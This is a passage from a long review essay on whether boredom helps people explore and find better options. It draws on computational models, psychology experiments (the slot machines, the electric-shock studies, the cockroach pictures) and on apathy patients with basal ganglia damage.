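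Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses similar arithmetic to explain why people move on from goals they have reached. An agent that chose goals purely for their value would keep choosing the nearest easy one, and would walk the same maze again and again to repeat its success. Gershman proposes that a goal's attraction is its value minus what the agent already expects from it. If finishing the maze is worth 10 and the agent expects 6, the attraction is 4. Once the agent has learned to expect 10, the attraction is zero and it looks for another goal. Gershman thus explains with a subtraction what Bench and Lench explained with fading emotions and boredom. He says his proposal is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm. One difficulty is that the agent has to anticipate which goals will turn out better than it expects.

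### The dark room

A program that seeks surprise can get stuck watching a television, but a program can also get stuck by avoiding surprise. Some neuroscientists, most prominently Karl Friston, think the brain's basic aim is to minimize surprise, roughly by avoiding sensations it did not expect. An empty, silent, dark room offers very little surprise, so if the theory is right, it seems that people should find such a room and stay there.

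Friston discussed this problem in 2012 with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark. Their main reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and evolution has given people expectations that a dark room does not meet. A human body in effect expects food, warmth and movement, so the hunger a person feels after a day in the room is highly surprising. This explains why people leave to eat, but less clearly why someone with a full refrigerator in her dark room would leave. Friston could say that people also expect some variety. That may be true, but then the expectation of variety plays the same role as a desire for it, and the theory has not explained where that desire comes from.

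Another reply is that a creature should reduce surprise over its whole future. If it will have to leave the room later, it should find out now what is outside. This gives it a reason to explore even if it isn't bored, as long as it expects to need the knowledge. It has no such reason if it can stay in the room forever and is sure that nothing will come through the door.

A third approach is to change the agent's goal. An agent rewarded for learning will not stay in a dark room, because it can predict the room perfectly within moments and then stops making progress. Schmidhuber's reward therefore gets an agent away from both the dark room and the television, if the agent can measure its progress well and has somewhere else to learn. The inspector's bench is a little like both places, and she could likewise leave it because she was no longer learning, without feeling any discomfort.

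### When a mind is wrong about its alternatives

All these methods depend on the agent's own estimates, which is the weakest point in the case against boredom. Suppose the inspector is certain that a day in the packing room will always be worth 0 to her and a day at the bench will always be worth 1. She then sees no value in looking in the packing room, so she never does, and she loses nothing by this if she is right.

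If she is wrong, and packing has been worth 3 since the new supervisor came, she loses 2 a day for as long as she stays at the bench, and she won't discover her mistake by working there. If she had overrated packing instead, she would have tried it, been disappointed and gone back. People can underrate an alternative for life because they never try it, whereas they tend to find out when they have overrated one.

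A push to look elsewhere would help here if it did not depend on her beliefs. Suppose she spends every twentieth day in the packing room, whatever she thinks of it, and stays if she finds it better. If she was right about packing, she loses 5 over five visits in 100 days. If packing is really worth 3, she finds out on day 20 and gains 2 a day from then on, or 162 in all. Following the rule makes her better off on average if there is more than about a 3% chance that she is wrong. People are wrong much more often than that about jobs they have not tried. But she would never adopt the rule based on her own calculation, because she thinks the chance is zero.

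A push of this kind helps most when someone is confident but mistaken, since someone who knows how uncertain she is can do better by calculating when to look. Bhaskara and Wang's results fit this pattern. Random wandering beat the programs whose rewards were based on poor estimates of where there was something to learn, including one that favored squares it had seldom visited, but it lost to the program that estimated this well.

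How far random movement can take an agent also matters. Bhaskara and Wang point out that wandering works unusually well on their grid, because it has no obstacles and a wandering agent drifts into the learnable half anyway. On the surface that Yu and colleagues used, random movement left the agent near the point that pulled it in, and it learned very little about the rest of the surface. Restlessness alone may well lead an inspector to spend a day in the packing room, but it is unlikely to get her through five years of medical school.

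Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, similarly distinguish random variation from curiosity. They argue that an agent built on a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, tries different things mainly because it picks its words partly at random. It can read the results of its actions, but the underlying model stays the same. If such an agent were studying a new material, it would generate many hypotheses and test them in an arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict what each experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, then run the experiment it expected to learn the most from. They leave open whether a language model might do something like this internally as it reads its results. Their argument is about which agents deserve to be called curious, and random variation can still produce good answers.

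Whether boredom can help someone who is wrongly certain depends on how it works. If it measured the value of information exactly, as the purest form of the mathematical view holds, the certain inspector would not feel bored and would stay where she was. Boredom can help her only if it is cruder than that and responds to repetition, or to the feeling that time is passing slowly, whatever she believes about packing. That crudeness is useful when her estimates are bad, but it means boredom would also bother people who are right to stay put.

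Some biases towards the unknown would not correct her either. In Gershman's model, an agent that overrates its prospects expects bad news from learning more, so it avoids information. He cites research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. An inspector who overrates the bench might likewise avoid asking the packers what they earn.

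### Whether the push has to be felt

These programs give no evidence that a push to explore has to feel bad. In Schmidhuber's system, the reward for progress is a number added to any other reward the program gets, and the program acts on the total.

People do not always act on their totals. The inspector might have a diary note to visit the packing room on the first of every month, and ignore it for years because her friends sit near the bench. Boredom would be harder for her to ignore. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they can learn what is dangerous, which suggests that knowledge is a poor substitute for an unpleasant feeling. The comparison is imperfect, because these people may not notice that they are hurt, while the inspector can read in her diary exactly what to do.

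If she does need a feeling, it might be a pleasant one such as curiosity, which could draw her to the packing room without making her suffer at the bench. But curiosity, as Seiler and Dan describe it, depends on a gap in what she knows, and she sees none if she is sure that she knows all about packing. She can still be bored, because she can want to do something else without having anything particular in mind. This seems the best reason to keep boredom even in a mind that is curious and good at arithmetic.

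The diary does not depend on her seeing a gap either, so a schedule could replace boredom if she kept to it. The schedule would have to suit the activity. Tyler points out that people hardly tire of food or sex, and it would be absurd to make her try a new career as often as a new lunch. She would also have to keep to the schedule when she disagreed with it. If she is sure that packing is worthless, each visit looks like a wasted day, and she has every reason to cross it out. She would have the same reason to get rid of her boredom, but people cannot simply decide to stop being bored. A mind that could edit itself might remove its boredom and never discover its mistake. Someone else could keep the diary for her, perhaps her employer, if he wanted her to find a better job.

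## Does boredom lead people to something better?

In both the functional and mathematical views, boredom is valuable because it prompts people to look for something else. This is true only if boredom makes people explore and exploring leaves them better off. Researchers have fairly good evidence that bored people do explore, but they know much less about whether what people find is better.

### Whether bored people explore

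*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, 25 students played a number-guessing game like the one that supported the mathematical view. They moved a slider to predict the next number, from 0 to 100, and scored more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed value, so students could gradually learn where to aim. In others the numbers were completely random, so there was nothing to learn. In a third kind of game, the computer showed the number first, and students only had to copy it.

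The students found copying the most boring and the learnable game the least, with random numbers in between. They grew more bored over time in all three. They also tended to be less bored in games where their predictions improved more, which supports a link between boredom and learning. But the value of information can't explain the whole ranking. Students learn nothing useful from copying or from random numbers, so the two should have been equally boring. Perhaps students searched the random numbers for a pattern before they gave up, or perhaps boredom responds partly to something simpler, such as a lack of surprise.

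In the second experiment, 20 students played the same games but could press a button at any time to switch to a new game of a random kind. Each game could last up to 100 trials, but nobody played one to the end. Students stayed longest in the learnable games and left the copying games early, even though copying paid best and points counted towards a bonus of up to $7.

Geana and colleagues suggest that this could have been sensible, because playing more games might teach a student to recognize the random ones sooner and quit them. But she doesn't need that skill to earn the most, because she can recognize a copying game at a glance. She should play all 100 trials of it and quit any other kind of game until she gets another copying game, which would take three tries on average. They also suggest, more convincingly, that because exploring is usually useful in real life, people may have a general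 taste for it that they follow even where it costs them money. The students might also have thought a more interesting hour was worth a dollar or two. This experiment didn't ask them how bored they were, so the link to boredom depends on the ratings from the first experiment.

The third experiment tested whether boredom depends on what else is available. Forty students spent 20 minutes choosing between two imaginary slot machines, knowing what they would have to do afterwards. Some expected to watch an educational video that other students had rated as very interesting, and some expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. The rest expected something in between. Students expecting the video found the slot machines more boring than those expecting to count words did, although everyone played the same game.

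Geana and colleagues also used the slot machines to measure exploration. Before each game a student saw three payouts from one machine and one from the other. She then had either one choice or six. Picking the less familiar machine when it looked worse was a form of exploration. Exploring is more useful with six choices left than with one. Students who were more bored explored more in the six-choice games. In the one-choice games the link was weaker and could easily have been due to chance.

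This is close to what the mathematical view predicts, but it is a correlation. Students were randomly assigned to expect the video or not, but how much they explored wasn't assigned, and people who get bored easily may explore more for some other reason. Some of the extra exploration was less consistent choosing, as one might expect from students who had stopped paying attention. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of it, because bored students also showed a stronger preference for the machine they knew less about. But if expecting the video made students explore, they were exploring in the wrong place, because nothing they learned about the slot machines could bring the video sooner.

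The samples were small, and some of the reported statistics don't match them. Statistical tests have degrees of freedom, numbers that depend on how many people and conditions are compared. For 25 people who each played three kinds of game, the usual test would have 2 and 48, but Geana and colleagues report 2 and 60. In the second experiment, some of the numbers fit 24 people rather than 20, and in the third, the main comparison fits 29 rather than 40. These may be mistakes, or the researchers may have left people out without saying so. The results could still be right, but the experiments need repeating with more people.

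In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) gave each person two buttons. One always showed the same picture of an ordinary object, while the other showed pictures from a set of 449. Neither button paid anything. Within a few dozen choices, people were pressing the varied button about 80% of the time, and the results were similar with spoken words instead of pictures. In a group of 53 students, those who avoided the monotonous button more also reported more boredom, with a modest correlation of 0.32.

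The varied button was the better of the two, but pressing it didn't prevent boredom. Average boredom rose from 35% of the scale before the task to 91% after it, and it rose whichever button people preferred.

Seiler and colleagues considered whether curiosity could explain these choices. They asked people how happy and how aroused they felt during the task, and how they would feel if they were bored or curious. The answers for the task resembled those for boredom. This shows that the session as a whole was boring, but not why anyone pressed a particular button, because someone who is bored with an experiment may still be briefly curious about the next picture.

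Another experiment, with 148 people, varied the number of pictures behind each button. People preferred eight pictures to one much more strongly than they preferred 64 to eight, although both were eightfold increases. Seiler and colleagues think people respond to the variety they have seen so far. In 100 choices nobody sees the full variety of a set of 64, so sets of eight and 64 seem more alike than they are. If work is similar, an inspector who rotated between a few jobs might get most of the relief that dozens would give her.

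### Evidence against opportunity cost

Embrey, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*, found less support for the idea that boredom depends on the alternatives. In three experiments, people worked at a mentally demanding task while the researchers varied the value of another one. In the first, changing how much the other task paid made no difference to how people felt about the task they were doing or how well they did it. In the second and third, changing how enjoyable the other task was may have affected boredom and sense of effort, but it didn't affect speed or accuracy. A 2024 conference abstract on the experiments, *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort*, had reported more firmly that an enjoyable alternative changed people's ratings.

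The first result is a problem for the broader version of the mathematical view, according to which the inspector gets bored whenever she could have a better-paid job. It is less of a problem for the version in which only information counts, since a higher wage elsewhere gives her no information. The results of the other two experiments partly match those of Geana and colleagues, whose students were more bored when they had an interesting video to look forward to.

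The steady performance counts against Kurzban's prediction that people put less mental effort into a task when the alternatives are worth more. But boredom may still make people explore, since an inspector might catch every crack until she walks out. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people avoid demanding tasks partly because they dislike making mistakes. This could explain why a novice inspector wants to leave, but not why an expert who rarely misses a crack does.

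Boredom can push people towards harder things as well as easier ones. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* reports 12 studies in which people repeatedly chose between a task that took mental effort, such as simple addition, and one that took none, such as watching a computer work or just sitting there. People often avoid the harder of two tasks, but in these studies they showed little sign of avoiding effort and sometimes seemed to prefer it. Someone with nothing to do might therefore welcome some work, but adding numbers for no purpose is not obviously better than sitting still.

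### Something different, even if it is unpleasant

In 2019, Shane Bench and Heather Lench published three experiments testing their theory that boredom makes people want a change of feeling. Newspapers and websites covered the experiments again in 2025, and *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) gives a full account.

In the first experiment, 55 students looked at the same neutral pictures over and over. They then chose between more neutral pictures and a new set that included cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant set, and students who were more bored were more likely to choose it.

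In the second experiment, 150 people were randomly assigned to view repeated pictures for about 12 minutes, or to view few or none. Everyone then chose between two new sets of pictures, one neutral and one unpleasant. Those who had seen the 12 minutes of repeated pictures were more likely to choose the unpleasant set, and they said they wanted something novel. The random assignment makes this better evidence that boredom affected the choice than a correlation would be.

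In the third experiment, 145 people grew bored with either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They could then pick a set that was more positive, more negative, neutral, or similar to the first. More than 70% picked a different kind of set, but about 75% would have done so by chance, because three of the four sets were different. The direction of the choices is more informative. People bored with pleasant pictures, such as skydivers and desserts, often moved to unpleasant ones, such as snarling dogs, while people bored with unpleasant pictures tended to move to pleasant ones.

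In *The meaning of boredom*, Lench (2016) went further and wrote that people "would rather view disgusting images than experience boredom." But looking at a picture of a cockroach has little downside, and the experiments offered a single choice with no lasting consequences. According to Dolan, the researchers didn't check whether the new pictures relieved anyone's boredom or improved their mood, so we don't know whether people were glad they chose the cockroaches.

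These people had seen samples, so they knew what to expect. They wanted a different feeling and were willing to accept a bad one. This fits Bench and Lench's theory, which doesn't require the new goal to be better. In Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?*, Lench says that the experiences bored people seek "can be beneficial or harmful". So an inspector can't count on boredom to lead her to a better job.

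### Electric shocks

A more famous experiment seems to show people hurting themselves out of boredom. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) gave 55 students a mild electric shock, and most said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think, beside a button that would deliver the same shock. Twenty-five pressed it, most of them only once or twice, but one pressed it 190 times. Scientific American's *Guys Prefer Electric Shocks to Boredom* reported that two thirds of the men and a quarter of the women had shocked themselves.

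Wilson and colleagues thought that people found it hard to entertain themselves with their thoughts and wanted to escape. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, looked at what the students had said. Of 18 who had said they would pay to avoid the shock but then shocked themselves, 14 mentioned curiosity or interest in the shock, and only four mentioned boredom. On average, students found the time alone both somewhat enjoyable and somewhat boring. They rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant, just below the neutral point on average.

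The students who shocked themselves reported about as much boredom as those who didn't. That seems to count against boredom as the cause, but the students rated their boredom afterwards. If the shocks relieved boredom, the students who shocked themselves might have started out more bored than the others and ended up about the same.

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested whether curiosity leads people to give themselves electric shocks, in four experiments with 254 people. They first adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. In the first experiment, people could choose a weaker shock, the familiar one, a stronger one, or one of random strength. Of the 70 people, 62 shocked themselves, and most of those 62 tried every kind, although someone who only wanted a distraction from their thoughts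 should have picked the weakest.

In the second experiment, people felt every kind of shock before the waiting period, which should have satisfied some of any curiosity about what the shocks were like. The share who shocked themselves fell from 89% to 80%, which Eder and colleagues count as significant. Their calculation seems to treat the 89% as exact, though. If one allows for chance in both experiments, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the earlier shocks made no difference. The typical number of button presses rose from 10 to 22, which is hard to explain if people pressed only to find out what the shocks felt like.

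The third experiment added a button that did nothing, which gave people something to do without any pain, yet 88% still gave themselves shocks. They pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes, starting after about 47 seconds on average. Curiosity explains this timing better than boredom, since people usually get more bored as they wait. In the fourth experiment, prompts helped some people think pleasant thoughts and led others to think unpleasant ones, but this made no clear difference to how many shocked themselves. People who reported more boredom pressed more often in the first experiment, but there was no reliable link in the other three.

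The best evidence that boredom itself leads people to shock themselves comes from studies that Danckert and Elpidorou describe. Researchers made some people bored and others sad, and the bored people pressed a button to shock themselves more often. Sadness is unpleasant too, so a wish to escape any bad feeling can't explain the difference. Curiosity might still play a part, because bored people have more attention to spare for the button than sad people, who have something to dwell on. It seems likely that boredom made people look for something to do and curiosity made the button attractive.

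If so, most of these people behaved sensibly. A student who gives herself one shock, finds that it still hurts and goes back to her thoughts has explored with very little harm to herself. It is much harder to defend the behavior of the student who pressed the button 190 times.

### Harm and the boredom-prone

Outside the laboratory, people who are often bored do worse in many ways. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* (Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues, 2022) lists studies linking boredom proneness to smoking, drug use, drinking, emotional eating, aggression and unsafe driving. Boredom-prone people also exercise less and withdraw more from others. Bench and Lench add dropping out of school and binge eating. If boredom led people to better things, one might expect the people who are bored most often to have found them.

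But boredom proneness is a poor measure of how often boredom signals a need for change. Bieleke and colleagues point out that it overlaps heavily with poor self-control, and that the questionnaire doesn't measure how strongly people want to escape from boredom. They surveyed 636 people online and measured these things separately. One set of questions covered the urge to escape, such as whether a person would do anything to stop feeling bored. Another covered what people did when bored. Good responses included being productive and doing things with long-term benefits, while bad ones included doing "nonsense" and having fun they might regret. The correlations were as follows.

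| | Good responses to boredom | Bad responses to boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom proneness | −0.36 | 0.59 |
| Urge to escape boredom | 0.20 | 0.21 |

People with a strong urge to escape boredom were slightly more likely to respond well and slightly more likely to respond badly. People prone to boredom mostly responded badly. The two traits were only weakly correlated (0.18). This supports the idea that boredom prompts people to do something else but doesn't determine what they choose.

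The results were less balanced when Bieleke and colleagues asked how often people did particular things, whether or not they were bored. People with a stronger urge to escape boredom reported somewhat more risky and harmful behavior and more screen time. They clearly reported more exercise, reading or contact with friends only when the analysis adjusted for boredom proneness. Bieleke and colleagues suggest that harmful activities are often easier to start.

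People gave all of these answers about themselves at a single time, so the answers can't establish what caused what. Heavy drinking might make the rest of life seem duller. One item on the boredom proneness questionnaire is about feeling "half-dead and dull" unless doing something exciting, "even dangerous". Someone who agrees with it is partly reporting a bad way of dealing with boredom, which may inflate the correlation between boredom proneness and bad ways of dealing with it.

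### Videos and creative work

Even a harmless response to boredom can fail to relieve it. In experiments by Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht (2024), people expected that switching between online videos would make them less bored, but being able to switch made them more bored than watching one video. Switching probably kept them from becoming absorbed in any of the videos. If boredom then leads people to switch even faster, they may become more bored still.

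Brief exploration can be misleading. The inspector might visit the packing room for ten minutes, find it confusing and leave, then do the same in the paint shop and the office. She would have explored a lot without learning which job she would like after a month.

Some evidence suggests that boredom makes people more creative. Sandi Mann and Rebekah Cadman (2014) found that people who had copied numbers out of a telephone directory were then better at thinking of uses for a pair of plastic cups than people who hadn't. In a second study, reading the directory helped more than copying from it on some measures, perhaps because it left more room to daydream. If daydreaming caused the improvement, people might get the same benefit without an unpleasant feeling. Doing better at this task also doesn't show that boredom helps with larger creative work, such as writing a good novel.

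Danckert and Elpidorou report that during the coronavirus pandemic, people who found productive outlets for their boredom had better mental health. But better mental health may also make it easier to start a project. Other people drank more or used more marijuana, perhaps partly because they were bored. The evidence on creativity is mixed and doesn't show that boredom usually leads people to make anything worthwhile.

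### A bad signal or a bad response

When boredom leads someone to do something foolish, the boredom may have been misleading because she had nothing to gain by looking elsewhere. For example, the inspector might give up the best job in town because she is bored. Or the person may have been right to want a change but chosen a bad one, as when the inspector would be happier as a packer but responds to her boredom by drinking at lunchtime.

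How to help her depends on whether the signal or her response is bad. If the signal is bad, it would make sense to reduce her boredom or teach her to ignore it, but if her response is bad, it would make more sense to leave her boredom alone and give her better things to do. Westgate (2019) writes that whether boredom is good or bad "rests ultimately on how we respond," which is true when the signal is accurate. When it isn't, the best response may be to continue the same activity and tolerate the boredom.

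Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in people who are prone to boredom. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that these people may misjudge how rewarding an activity is or fail to notice their own progress, and either would make their boredom a bad signal. Bambrah (2019), in *Is Trait Boredom About What You Feel*, starts from the idea that they feel much the same as others in a boring situation but want to respond to it differently. The correlations that Bieleke and colleagues found between boredom proneness and bad responses are compatible with both explanations.

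To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what people could gain by looking elsewhere, which most experiments don't measure. Suppose they let 200 inspectors try packing and then sent them back to the bench. For half of them, chosen at random, the packing room would change every few days, so it would be worth another look. For the other half, it would stay the same, slightly worse than the bench. The researchers would tell all the inspectors which kind they had. If boredom is a good signal, the first group should get more bored at the bench. If both groups got equally bored, their boredom would depend on the balls, not on what they could gain by leaving.

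The researchers could test the response by dividing the first group again at random. When they got bored, some inspectors would have to stay at the bench, some could go only to the packing room, and some could do whatever they liked, including looking at their phones. If those who went to the packing room ended up better off than those who stayed, but those with a free choice did not, then boredom would have correctly signaled that there was something better to do, but the inspectors would have responded to it badly. If going to the packing room didn't help either, there would have been little to gain by leaving, and the boredom would have been misleading.

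This still wouldn't show that boredom was the cause. An inspector might visit the packing room because she had worked out that it was worth a look. The researchers would also have to change how bored people were without changing the job or the alternatives. They might do this with a clock rigged to run slow, as in the earlier experiment. If inspectors with slow clocks looked around more and ended up in better jobs, that would be good evidence that boredom itself had helped them.

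Such a study would have to measure how much people gained as well as how often, because looking for something better can be worthwhile even if it usually fails, as in the packing room example. Most experiments so far lasted an hour or less and offered pictures, shocks or points, so nobody in them could have discovered a new trade or a lifelong interest.

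## People who do not get bored: evidence from brain disease and drugs

Studying people who lack boredom is another way to learn what it does. Some patients stop getting bored after a brain injury, some drugs make dull work interesting, and a few healthy people say they are never bored. If boredom usually leads people to better things, these people should miss out on some of them.

However, no known patient has lost only boredom. A man who lies in bed all week without getting bored has probably also lost his ambitions and much of his interest in other people, and either loss could explain why he stays in bed. So each case is only partial evidence, and its strength depends on what else the person has lost.

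### Patients who start almost nothing

In 1981, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described a condition that he and a colleague later called auto-activation deficit. It follows damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* ranks it as the most severe form of apathy. Patients keep most of their intelligence and generally do what other people ask of them, but they start almost nothing themselves.

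In *Empty mind* (2002), Bernard Baars quotes several cases from a 2001 paper by Laplane and Dubois. One patient had been an active businessman until a wasp sting left him with brain damage, perhaps through an allergic reaction. He then did almost nothing all day and showed no interest in anybody. Later he could buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television, and he could play bridge at a high level when someone got him started. He was "not bored by his condition, but it surprised him." Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and said he was waiting for a light. A third stood with his hands on a lawn mower for 45 minutes, unable to begin, until his son told him to move.

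Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a university professor whom doctors followed for more than seven years after small strokes on both sides of his brain. Before the strokes, he used to start work at three in the morning, and he also gardened and did fine cooking. Afterward, he had to force himself to get up, and he did things only because he ought to. He still taught occasionally and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. In all those years he "never seemed bored or anxious". He would sit silently in front of his neurologist, waiting for the first question, and when asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking about nothing.

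This may be why he was never bored. He wanted nothing, so he had no frustrated wishes, and his mind did not wander.

The professor's memory was intact and his intelligence high, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. In this test, a person has to discover a secret rule for sorting cards by trying different ways of sorting and hearing whether each card is right. He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. The test requires exploration, so his failure might reflect the same loss as his silence. But people also fail it for other reasons, such as being unable to drop a wrong idea.

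Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a more dangerous case. On a hot day Mr. M dived into his pool, took a couple of strong strokes and stopped. He breathed out, sank to the bottom and realized, without much alarm, that he was drowning. He knew a few kicks would get him to the surface, but he could not bring himself to make them. His daughter saw him and jumped in, and seeing her was enough to make him swim up. He told his family he just hadn't wanted to swim any more. Doctors found two large tumors in his brain, one pressing on his basal ganglia. Within weeks he was spending whole days in bed, neither bored nor impatient, and his wife thought he would have starved without her.

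A young woman in Marseille had similar damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. According to Habib, her parents once left her on a bench in a village square in the morning and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time they left her in the shade on a beach, and she was badly sunburned because she didn't move when the shade did. According to Scientific American, she felt the heat but made no effort to get out of it.

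Fear and the need for air normally get a drowning person to the surface, and pain normally moves a sunbather into the shade. Mr M and the young woman had stopped responding to these as well, so a lack of boredom does not explain their accidents. Someone who had lost only boredom would presumably still swim to the surface or move out of the sun.

Other patients were just as severely affected. Habib describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and who ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favorites. A 70-year-old teacher said that her nephew's death would once have devastated her but was now "not such a big deal". It is unclear how much these patients still feel. Scientific American describes them as almost incapable of emotion, while Habib thinks they may have feelings that they no longer express.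 *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* reports a view closer to Habib's, that the patient still processes a situation emotionally but the link between a reward and the behavior that would earn it is weak.

Habib explains the condition with three circuits that run between the basal ganglia and the rest of the brain. One carries the emotional value of things, another controls movement and the third supports spontaneous thought. In his account, the emotional circuit drives the other two, so if it stops, the patient neither moves nor thinks unless somebody else sets the other circuits going. Laplane thought instead that the damage left the frontal lobes short of general stimulation. Either explanation could account for the lawn mower, but Habib's better explains why patients who can think perfectly well have nothing on their minds.

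Such a patient doesn't complain and does as he is told, but he stops soon after people stop prompting him. Habib quotes a report on a successful traveling salesman with damage to the thalamus, which belongs to the same circuits. The salesman broke off whatever he was doing as soon as people stopped encouraging him. Each morning the staff got him to dress, and he then went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. A ball inspector in this condition would need someone beside her to prompt her for every row. Habib also notes that prompting sometimes fails.

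### Getting the drive back

A drug that restores a patient's drive may show what the patient was lacking. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He had normal intelligence and was not depressed. He scored 8 out of 12 on an apathy scale where scores above 4 are abnormal. He said his friends thought he had become boring, but Adam and colleagues don't report whether he was bored.

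They measured how much rewards affected him by tracking his eyes. In one game, a light turned from red to amber to green, and KD had to look at a target as soon as possible after it turned green. The reward shrank quickly with delay:

reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

Here t is the time in milliseconds since the light turned green. A player who waits for the light and looks 280 milliseconds later earns about 9 pence. One who guesses when it will change and looks after 63 milliseconds earns about 80 pence, but looking before it changes costs 10 pence, so players had to take chances to earn well. Healthy men moved their eyes early on 42% of trials, were right about half the time, and moved early more often as the session went on. KD moved early on 8% of trials at the start and 7% at the end.

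In a second game, only the targets on one side paid anything. Healthy men were slightly faster to look at targets on that side, but KD was equally fast on both sides.

Adam and colleagues then gave him levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, a chemical that helps rewards motivate action. After some months they stopped the levodopa for four weeks, then gave him ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

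| | Early eye movements | Pence per trial | Speed advantage for the paying side (thousandths of a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18 | 13 |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14 | 1 |
| KD after months on levodopa | 33% | 23 | 36 |
| KD after four weeks off drugs | About as before treatment | 14 | Not reliable |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27 | 25 |

On ropinirole, his apathy score fell to 4, which is normal. He talked more freely, took more interest in what was going on around him and found a job.

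KD was a single case, and Adam and colleagues did not compare his treatment with a placebo. Practice could also have made him better at the games. But practice doesn't explain why he got worse when the drug stopped and better when treatment resumed, and a dose of levodopa made no difference to healthy people. He may have been avoiding risk in the traffic light game, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge, but he also ignored the rewards in the second game, which carried no penalties.

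KD's problem with the traffic light resembles the inspector's with the packing room. Moving early usually earned KD more than waiting if he timed it well, but he tried it too seldom to learn how. The drug seems to have helped by making rewards matter to him again. *Disconnecting force from money* similarly proposes that patients with auto-activation deficit fail to turn an expected reward into effort. This would also explain why they don't get bored, if boredom depends on the value of what a person could be doing instead. Someone who isn't drawn to any alternative wouldn't feel he was missing anything by staying in bed.

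Dopamine drugs don't help everyone. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, describe LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide who overdosed on heroin and woke from a 15-day coma with no initiative and, he said, an empty mind. Levodopa made no difference, but much of his drive came back over three years. He chose films to watch, went shopping and began to dream again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75% between the second year and the end of the third, but he still had great trouble planning anything complicated. So wanting to do something and working out how to do it are at least partly separate.

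*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients who often talk about their plans and goals but lack the drive to begin. They might well be bored, since they want to be engaged and cannot manage it. Psychiatric patients can also be bored, and Gurrieri and colleagues report that those on closed wards are more bored than those on open ones. So inactivity alone doesn't prevent boredom. The professor seems to have escaped boredom because he had stopped wanting anything.

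### A furnished waiting room

Case reports tend to describe the most striking incidents. Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019) made a more systematic record in *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*. They filmed 14 patients with frontotemporal dementia and 14 healthy people of similar age during seven minutes in a furnished waiting room. This kind of dementia damages the frontal lobes, which help people start and control their actions, and nearly always causes apathy. The researchers asked beforehand what each person liked to eat, drink, read and listen to, and stocked the room accordingly. They told people to make themselves at ease and encouraged them to explore.

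The patients spent 28% of the time doing nothing, compared with 4% for the healthy people. Most of the patients went straight to a chair or the sofa and stayed still for more than a minute, which no healthy person did. But the two groups did not reliably differ in how much they explored over the whole seven minutes. The healthy people explored more in the first two minutes, and the patients explored more in the last three, when the healthy people had mostly settled down to something, such as a magazine.

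The patients may have explored because they couldn't hold back from whatever caught their eye, rather than because they were looking for something to do. Those who explored more also made more mistakes on a test in which they had to finish sentences with words that made no sense. Given a sentence about London being a lively place, for example, they had to hold back the word "city" and say something like "banana". The patients examined the sink seven times and the books and magazines five times, while the healthy people examined the books and magazines 17 times and never examined the sink.

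The study was small, and its patients ranged from some who were never inactive to one who did nothing 88% of the time. The researchers knew who was a patient when they classified what people did, and the patients' illness had affected their thinking as well as their drive. Participants also had little to lose by spending seven minutes on a comfortable sofa. Batrancourt and colleagues did not measure boredom, and although apathetic people were slow to look around, a healthy person who was content might have sat down too.

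### People who cannot leave a pointless task

Some people who seem not to get bored are still very active. A few of the patients with auto-activation deficit repeated pointless acts, such as counting ceiling tiles or switching a light on and off. In punding, people sort, tidy or dismantle things for hours to no purpose and find it hard to stop. Punding occurs with stimulant abuse and with dopamine drugs taken for Parkinson's disease.

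Yoo, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson's Disease with Punding*, found punding in 10 of 186 patients at a clinic in Seoul. Eight of the ten repeated an activity from a previous job or hobby. A farm worker sorted his tools for three hours, apparently every day. A housewife tidied her house for eight hours, and an insurance salesman checked his email for five. In seven patients, the punding began within six months of an increase in their medication, and it was more severe in patients on higher doses.

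One of the ten was a professor of piano, who was included because she played for four hours. Many pianists do that by choice. Her playing can count as punding only if she couldn't stop or if it crowded out the rest of her life, and a list of activities and hours cannot show whether either was true.

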